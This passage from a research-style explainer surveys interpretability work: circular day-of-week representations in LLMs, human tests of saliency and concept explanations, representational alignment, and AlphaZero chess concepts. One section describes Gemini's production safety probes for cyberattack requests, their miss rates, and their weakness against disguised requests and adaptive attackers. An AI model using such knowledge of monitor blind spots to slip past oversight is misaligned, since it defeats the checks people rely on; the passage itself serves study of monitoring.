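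If the days of the week lie on a circle, with Monday at angle 0 and each following day 51.4 degrees further round, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a probe for "Monday" works. But no single direction corresponds to "one day later". The arrows from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Moving every day forward requires a rotation, which needs two dimensions.

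Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when a two-dimensional concept is more than a pair of simpler ones. They call a concept reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be two separate concepts if they varied independently. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one limits the other to at most two values.

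Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them to calculate with days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday. They still consider the circles linear in a weaker sense, because each lies in a plane within the activation space. Some concepts therefore have to be represented by a small set of directions instead of one.

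Researchers disagree about what the points between the days on the circle represent. Engels and colleagues reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifting a day's activations towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing its activations towards a neighbouring day barely changed the predicted hour, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

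When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations round the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour stayed almost constant near each day's position and changed quickly in between. Activations from natural text also formed seven clusters, with few in between. These results are good evidence against treating a smooth curve through a few points as a continuous concept. They don't support a return to the one-dimensional hypothesis, because the seven clusters are still arranged in a circle.

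### Probes that monitor Gemini

A company that monitors a deployed model with a probe needs to know how often the probe is wrong, whatever the shape of the concept. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported error rates for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers developed these probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. A probe adds little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

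The table compares a simple linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier. The figures come from research test sets, so error rates on live traffic may differ.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
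| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all tokens, which dilutes a short signal. If 10 tokens score 5 and 100,000 tokens score −1, the average is almost −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long requests. As a compromise, the selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it is no longer a single concept direction.

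Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short inputs. Another design, trained directly on long inputs, also worked and missed 1.3 percent of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short requests were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only about one alarm in 80 would be real. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites related work in which a classifier that ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.94, could still make AI agents less successful when it was used to intervene.

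Google DeepMind combines the two kinds of classifier, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. When about 8 percent of requests went to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. It cost roughly one fiftieth as much as using Flash for every request.

Deliberately disguised requests remain a problem for every method. On one test set of such requests, the selected probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

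## Testing whether explanations help people

Google can judge a monitoring probe by its error rate because another program acts on the result. An explanation is meant for a person, so its value also depends on what that person can do with it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed testing whether explanations help people with measurable tasks, such as predicting a model's output, finding its errors or working out what would change its answer.

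They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real work | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people, on a simplified task | Participants predict a classifier's output for an image |
| Functionally grounded | None | A program measures how few concepts an explanation uses |

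The first level gives the strongest evidence but requires the most resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the third level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure. Completeness scores and tests that remove concepts from the activations belong to this level.

### Fifty people with saliency maps

In the TCAV paper's human-grounded test of saliency maps, Kim and colleagues asked 50 online workers whether a network from the captioned-image experiment relied more on the picture or on the caption. Each worker saw maps from one of two networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with 100 percent noise in the captions. In each of six tasks, the worker looked at four images with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

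The experiment used two kinds of saliency map. The maps conveyed which cue was more important only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and whenever one kind conveyed the right answer, the other didn't. For cabs, workers who saw maps from the network with correct captions thought the caption mattered more, although the network had relied more on the picture.

Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they had understood the network. Because there was no group without maps, this doesn't show that the maps made people overconfident.

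The experiment doesn't show that people do better with concepts either, because Kim and colleagues compared the workers' answers with TCAV scores that the workers never saw. Showing them the scores would also have been a weak test. Someone told that the picture scores 0.9 and the caption 0.2 can answer by comparing the two numbers, without learning how the network will treat a new image.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

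If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should look different for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

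Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a network.

Other methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their products are also 0, and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradient is random. The signs of the values did change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, but a viewer could easily miss that.

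The TCAV paper cited an early version of these results as evidence of a weakness in saliency maps. In her 2023 talk, Kim said the results had bothered her since 2018. She showed the audience maps from a trained network and a randomised one, then said she had swapped the two and nobody had noticed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the earlier conclusion about guided backpropagation by showing that the result of the weight test depends on the images. This is probably because maps from very different networks may all highlight the same object when a photograph contains only one prominent object. Guided backpropagation passed the test when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive, and passing shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned, not that the map is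 correct.

Concept methods need the same check, given the large TCAV effects that Rahman and colleagues found in a network trained on shuffled diagnoses.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, another paper Kim co-wrote, examined what a user can infer from two widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients. Both compare a prediction with the model's average output on a baseline, which may be the training data or a single input such as an all-black image. They also share two properties:

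- Completeness means that the attributions of all features add up to the prediction minus the average baseline output.
- Linearity means that if a model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

Suppose a loan model uses only income. An applicant earns $50,000, the baseline is a person who earns $20,000, and both get a score of 0.6. By completeness, the attribution of income is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But any of these three models would fit:

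| Income | $20,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Earning more would make no difference under model A, help the applicant under model B, and hurt them under model C. The attribution is 0 in all three cases, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether earning more would help.

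The theorem extends this to models with many features. It applies to any rule a user might have for deciding from the attributions alone whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. The rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst and its success rate on the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 1, which is also the total for tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as an all-black image normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption. Models B and C show why it is needed, because each has a bend at $35,000 that brings the attribution back to zero.

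This is a worst-case result, so attributions could still be informative for the networks people actually train. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether someone could use the attributions to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on that feature at all. They determined the correct answers by varying the feature by up to 10 percent of its range and rerunning the network.

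SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two similar local methods sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image results are less damaging than they sound, because each question was about a single pixel, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. However, the theorem also covers groups of features.

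*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together.

Under the theorem, users can still rely on the gradient for questions about very small changes, and for larger ones they can change the input and rerun the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than a feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least 0.01 anywhere as the feature increases by up to 0.05. A change of 0.01 then needs the feature to increase by 0.01 to build up and by another 0.01 to disappear, which is 40 percent of the range. Testing one randomly chosen value detects the change with probability 0.4, and testing five detects it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number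 of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features would take roughly 20,000 runs for similar reliability.

They conclude that researchers should define the task first. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite a study of cancer trials that treated near-zero attributions as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Kim drew the same lesson in her talk and told developers to ask what question their method should answer.

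The theorem doesn't apply to TCAV, which uses gradients and no baseline, but only experiments with people can provide evidence that TCAV helps them.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed an experiment in which participants could not simply read the model's answer off the explanation. Participants studied five images, each with the model's prediction and an explanation of it. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with further images. An explanation could therefore help only if it taught them something that applied to new images.

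The study recruited 1,150 online workers and tested three tasks, with about 30 people in each group. In the first task, a biased model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. The second used two plant families whose leaves look alike to non-experts. The third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes that a standard network often confused. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images, so participants couldn't succeed just by naming the animal.

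One group saw no explanations and another saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas without using the model. Six more groups each saw a different kind of saliency map. The table shows accuracy in the last of the three rounds.

| Task | No explanation | Uninformative map | Best saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

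Over all three rounds, three of the six saliency methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves. The differences on the fox task were not significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak because the uninformative maps slightly improved accuracy on the leaves.

They suggest that saliency maps failed on the foxes because the maps show where to look but not what to look for. If the maps highlight the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. In their data, the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

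Missing information about "what" is at best part of the problem. Concepts are meant to supply that information, but in the CRAFT study, which used the same three tasks, they helped with the huskies and the leaves but not with the foxes. The image crops that CRAFT showed people may also have failed to convey the relevant feature.

Colin and colleagues also describe another experiment, which used synthetic images so that the researchers knew which features biased the model. Participants were no better at identifying those features with concept-based explanations than with no explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to alter the prediction, did not help either.

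### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people can work with long lists of concepts. They explained a scene classifier by giving each concept a positive or negative weight for each class and adding up the weights of the concepts present in a photograph. One explanation for "bedroom" used 37 concepts, including +4.2 for a bed and −1.3 for a sofa. If a photograph contains both, these two weights add up to 2.9, but a participant who overlooks the bed gets −1.3.

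The study divided 125 online workers into four groups. In three of them, participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they saw in each photograph. Software added up the scores for four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group instead saw ten example images for each class. For the concept groups, the table gives the accuracy of the class that scored highest based on the concepts each participant marked.

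| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | n/a | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Participants shown more concepts took longer and missed more of them. The concept groups predicted the model only slightly better than the group shown example images, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent range for the advantage of 8 concepts over examples runs from about −9 to +18 percentage points. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much either kind helped.

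Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's actual prediction, which favoured concept-based explanations. Someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100 percent. The shortfall of about 36 points therefore came from mistakes in recognising concepts, which shows that even an accurate explanation can fail if its user can't apply the concepts reliably.

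Participants also saw how often explanations of each length matched the model, then chose the length they preferred. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32, though they acknowledge that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list. The limit is sensible for lay users, but it rests mostly on preference, since accuracy was nearly the same with 8 concepts as with 32.

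Asking people which explanations they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concept-based explanations because they resemble human reasoning. This resemblance could make an explanation persuasive even when it is wrong. In the dog-breed experiment, TCAV results lowered people's ratings of the faulty network, but a rating doesn't show whether people can tell which of a model's answers to reject.

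### Replacing participants with a program

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers often use automatic measures instead. One of the most common involves removing the pixels a saliency map ranks highest and recording how much the class score falls. Colin and colleagues found that this measure didn't predict which maps helped people. If anything, the maps that scored best on it tended to help less.

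*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) is a more successful example. In earlier experiments, people looked at images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the people with a program that compares images by visual similarity. Its scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allowed.

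Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the program on units that nobody had rated. They used it to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and 236 online workers did the same task. People did best on the units predicted to be easy, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on those predicted to be hard. The researchers then ran the program on more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

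Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers should use automatic measures in this way. But the validation covers only this task, which uses images that produce extreme activations in a unit. A high score doesn't mean people can predict the unit's response to ordinary images or find the model's errors.

### A fair test

A fair test of concept explanations needs a task with known answers. Researchers could train one network to rely on hospital tags in knee X-rays and another to ignore them, then confirm the difference by adding tags to images. Participants would study one network's predictions on a set of images, then predict its answers on new images and decide which of those answers to accept.

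One group should see only the model's predictions, to measure what people learn without explanations. A second should see concept scores as well, and a third should see an alternative such as saliency maps or example images, since any benefit may come from explanations in general rather than from concepts. A fourth group, given uninformative explanations, would help test whether people simply pay more attention when there is more to look at. Participants should then predict the model's output on new images without explanations, as in Colin and colleagues' study, so that the explanations can't give away the answers.

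The images must include many cases where the model is wrong, and researchers should report those results separately. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 64 of the 80 correct answers and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 72 good decisions. With explanations, they accept 76 correct answers but reject only 2 wrong ones, making 78 good decisions. The total improves even though people catch fewer of the model's errors, so researchers who reported only the total would count an increase in misplaced trust as a success.

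The groups also need to be large enough to detect the effect being tested. If participants vary as much as they did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 460 people per group, compared with roughly 30 in that study. Recruiting that many online workers is feasible, but researchers studying radiologists would have to reduce the variation, for example by giving each person many more cases, or accept that they can detect only large effects.

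## Measuring how far human and machine representations overlap

Kim draws what machines represent and what people represent as two overlapping circles, M and H, without specifying how much they overlap. Nobody can list the contents of either circle, so researchers estimate the overlap indirectly. They show the same items to people and to a model, then compare which items each treats as similar.

### Representational similarity analysis

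One can't compare a network's activations directly with a person's ratings or choices, but one can turn both into distances between items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, has three steps:

1. Collect a dissimilarity for every pair of items from people, for example by asking them to rate the pairs.
2. Compute the distance between the model's activation vectors for every pair.
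3. Correlate the two lists.

With three items, the lists have three entries:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 6 | 6 |

Many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its position in the list. Both lists have the order 1, 2, 3, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though the dog is five times as far from the car as from the cat for people and only one and a half times as far for the model. Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves, is 0.82. Two random orders of three pairs would match one time in six, so real studies need many more items, such as a hundred photographs, which give 4,950 pairs.

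A high correlation doesn't show why the model and people agree. If the images showed dogs and cats on grass and cars on roads, a model that responded only to the background could match people's ratings.

RSA also can't detect whether a model's directions correspond to human concepts. In the earlier example with scores s for stripes and g for grass, replacing them with s + g and s − g multiplies every distance by √2. The order of the distances doesn't change, so the rank correlation would still be 1, although the new scores no longer match familiar concepts. An RSA correlation of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that M and H share 55 percent of their concepts.

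### Measuring, bridging and increasing alignment

Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers all compare representations, often without knowing of each other's methods. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a paper Kim co-wrote, propose a common framework. They define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree, and distinguish three aims:

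- **Measuring** alignment means estimating how similar two systems are, usually without changing either, as RSA does.
- **Bridging** means bringing two representations into a shared space. For example, neuroscientists map brain scans of different people into common coordinates so that they can pool the data.
- **Increasing** alignment means changing at least one system to make it more like the other.

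A CAV can be seen as a link between human and machine representations for a single concept, and a concept bottleneck model as a way to increase alignment between them on the concepts its designer chose.

The framework paper cites a study in which most vision models agreed poorly with people's similarity judgements, but a linear transformation fitted to those judgements brought them much closer. The models' activations evidently contained much of the relevant information, but weighted differently from how people weight it. Because the transformation learned its weights from people's judgements, the improved agreement doesn't measure how human-like the original models were.

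More alignment isn't always more useful, either. Another study in the same review found a U-shaped relationship, in which models highly aligned with people and models highly misaligned with them could both learn from fewer examples than models in between.

### The properties behind similarity judgements

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) goes beyond a single score by comparing the properties that people and an image network use. It uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. The network's pick is the object outside the pair with the smallest distance between them. In the table above, both people and the model would pick the car.

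Analyzing many such choices yields a limited number of dimensions that explain them, such as how animal-like or red an object is. The analysis found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. People's dimensions were mainly semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is, while the network's were mainly visual. The RSA correlation between the human and network representations was 0.55, a moderate agreement that would not have revealed this difference on its own.

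The overlap between human and machine representations matters when people name a network's concepts. A network may group lemons with limes because of their shape and texture, while a person would group them because both are citrus fruits. The label "citrus" would seem to fit the network's group, but the network might leave out a slice of lemon or include a yellow ball.

### Training models on human judgements

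If models and people weigh properties differently, one can try to train the difference away. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this with a method called AligNet, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in November 2025 on the paper's publication in *Nature*. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they first built a model to imitate them:

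1. They fitted a transformation to one vision model so that it predicted people's odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" was right 61.7 percent of the time, when disagreement among people limits any model to about 67 percent.
2. They used the teacher to group photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and to judge new sets of three.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including its uncertainty.

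To test the results, they collected new human choices at three levels. Coarse questions compared very different categories, fine ones compared items within a category, and boundary questions tested whether a model could tell where a category ends. The table shows how often the models chose the answer most people gave, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

| Level | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
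|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The coarse level improved most. Before the training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The aligned models scored higher than people at this level because the test counts the majority's answer as correct. Individual people often disagree with the majority, so a model can outscore them without being more humanlike.

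Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared the models' uncertainty with the time people took to answer. For coarse questions, the correlation was at most 0.18 before alignment training and about 0.5 afterwards. The aligned models therefore tended to have higher uncertainty on questions that people found hard, although they were not directly trained to do so.

The training also improved performance on ordinary tasks. When the models had to learn each category from a single labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. People defined the categories in those tasks, so the results don't show that human-like representations would help with a problem that people solve badly.

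### Convergence among models

AligNet changes models deliberately, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models become more alike even without such training. They hypothesise that networks trained with different objectives, data and media converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They also found that better language models agreed more with vision models, even when neither kind had been trained on the other's data.

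Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models by comparing nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they found the ten images the vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions the language model placed closest to its caption. If three of the ten captions belong to images among the first ten, the score is 0.3. The highest average score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

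Their theoretical argument concerns models that learn which things occur together. For a certain class of such models, the ideal similarity between two observations a and b is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a given b) / P(a)]

If dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes but in 40 percent of scenes with a lead, the pointwise mutual information of "dog" and "lead" is log 4, or about 1.39. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, counting pictures and counting descriptions would give the same value, so two ideal learners, one trained on images and the other on text, would learn the same similarities.

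Real images and texts don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a model can't represent information its data lacks. They expect agreement to rise as the data becomes richer, and found that longer captions increased it.

Later studies have challenged the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. Some measures give higher scores to layers with more units, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

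To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, and recompute the score each time. Suppose the real score is 0.40 and 95 percent of the shuffled scores are below 0.25. The corrected score is then (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the complete tables of similarities, and its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

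The objection in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) seems the strongest because it applies to nearest neighbours too. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. Enlarging the collection to 15 million lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model's nearest neighbours might now be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car.

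Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of the small collection and less than a millionth of the large one, so the second test is much stricter. When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1 percent, agreement stayed stable. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the strict test, so its strictness alone can't explain why agreement between vision and language nearly vanished. Richer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words without closing the gap.

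They also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. The trend partly continued when the models were measured by tests closer to predicting text, but not when they were measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, where agreement with vision models seemed to level off. All the vision models in this check came from one family, which may have limited the agreement.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree largely because some apply stricter criteria than others. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of distances and on the nearest neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. The dog, cat and car example meets the criterion for order but not the one for distance.

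Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence against overall convergence. For one family of language models, correcting the best match among layers changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict that drop from properties of the individual models, which suggests that the correction caused much of it. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend did not reverse. They consider overall convergence an open question, which seems fair.

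*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models converge on the relations between items, not on distances. Shi and colleagues examined one of its measures, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For dog, cat and car, this set links dog to cat and dog to car for both people and the model. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little to the neighbour score.

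Some similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 among language models with random weights and 0.612 among trained ones. Untrained models of similar design may score high because they process the same words in similar ways. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence of shared knowledge, though this result doesn't refute the claim that trained models converge as they improve.

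Together, the studies support a modest version of the hypothesis. Capable models tend to agree on broad groupings, but vision and language models differ on finer distinctions.

### Convergence with people

Models could converge with one another without becoming more like people. Suppose two models group things by colour, placing a brown dog closer to a brown car than to a white cat. Both might have distances of 5, 1 and 6 for dog–cat, dog–car and cat–car. The rank correlation between the models is then 1, but each model's rank correlation with the people in the earlier table is only 0.5.

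Convergence with people, on the other hand, would make models more like each other. The AligNet models did become much more alike after the training, which is unsurprising because they learned from the same teacher.

Evidence is mixed on whether models become more human-like simply by getting better. The 2023 framework paper cites findings that better-performing object recognition models often agreed less with human judgements, and that leading language models of the time failed to match important aspects of how people organise concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two much larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the small aligned ones. This is evidence against the idea that size alone closes the gap, although Google has since released newer models.

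*Universal dimensions of visual representation*, by contrast, compared image networks with brain scans and found that the dimensions most similar to human brain responses were those that many networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely lowered its similarity to the brain. This suggests that the dimensions models share with each other are also the ones they share with people. The paper doesn't show whether the remaining dimensions, where one would look for M−H, shrink or grow as models improve.

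Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people. They disagree with Huh and colleagues less than it seems, because their examples are AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well and say that specialised ones might not converge. Huh and colleagues also point out that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This would affect a model less if it learned mainly from its own play or from experiments.

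### What would settle each question

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that assessing the convergence claim requires specifying what is being compared and what counts as the same. Some choices make the answer trivial. For example, if a layer has more units than there are test items, a linear map can usually match it to any other representation of those items.

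To test convergence among models, researchers should choose the items, layers and criterion in advance. They should compare models of increasing ability that differ in design and training data, correct for chance, and include untrained copies. The most informative comparison is with a ceiling, such as the agreement between two good models trained on the same medium. The hypothesis gains support if agreement between vision and language models keeps rising towards that ceiling on fine distinctions. If agreement levels off well below it, as Koepke and colleagues found, the evidence supports only the modest version of the hypothesis.

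A test of convergence with people needs human judgements of the same items and models not trained on such judgements. Agreement between people sets the ceiling, and researchers should measure it within and across cultures because people don't share a single H. Brain scans could supplement the judgements. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) assumes that brains share the same representation and derives three predictions from the hypothesis: models should match brain data better if they are larger, if they train on more kinds of tasks, and if they handle several media.

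Hewitt and colleagues' prediction would be better tested in a field where machines have overtaken people, such as Go, than on everyday photographs, because people already recognise dogs and cars very well. Researchers could ask strong Go players which positions resemble each other, then compare their answers with how similarly programs of amateur to superhuman strength represent the same positions. If agreement rises until the programs reach the players' level and then falls, the prediction is right for Go. If agreement keeps rising towards the level at which the players agree with one another, the stronger programs are probably using familiar concepts better, at least for the positions in the test.

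## Learning chess concepts that only the machine had

Chess programs overtook people well before Go programs did, and chess offers a direct way to test whether people can learn from M−H, the part of a machine's knowledge that they lack. In her 2023 talk, Kim gave reasons to doubt that such a test is possible, because it is hard to tell that a machine knows more than people do, to decide whom to teach, and to verify that they have learned anything. Chess removes much of this difficulty. The Elo system rates both people and programs from their game results, and tournaments show who the strongest players are. Researchers can test whether a player has learned something by asking for a move in a new position.

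These experiments used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the current position and some earlier ones, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Monte Carlo tree search then explores continuations. It follows a line of moves, gets the network's estimate for the position it reaches, and uses that estimate to decide which line to explore next, so promising moves receive more visits. During training, the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game, so its initial move probabilities and outcome estimates gradually come to reflect what the search finds.

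### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it was not obvious that M and H would overlap. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its network. They defined a concept as a function that computes a number from a position, for example 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for features such as king safety, and the researchers wrote another 116. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained sparse linear probes to predict each concept from each layer's activations. They repeated this at many points during a training run of one million steps.

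For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. Accuracy rose through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then leveled off. Probes fitted to the raw input or to an untrained network did poorly, so training had made the concepts easier to read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence shows only correlation.

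The exceptions are more relevant to M−H. The probe for Stockfish's measure of threats got better at first and then worse as AlphaZero became stronger. The probe for Stockfish's total score favoured White much more than Stockfish did in 12 extreme cases, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. The network's activations apparently reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula did not. So when a machine's activations fit a human formula badly, the machine may have a better version of the same concept.

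### Finding a vector along the chosen line

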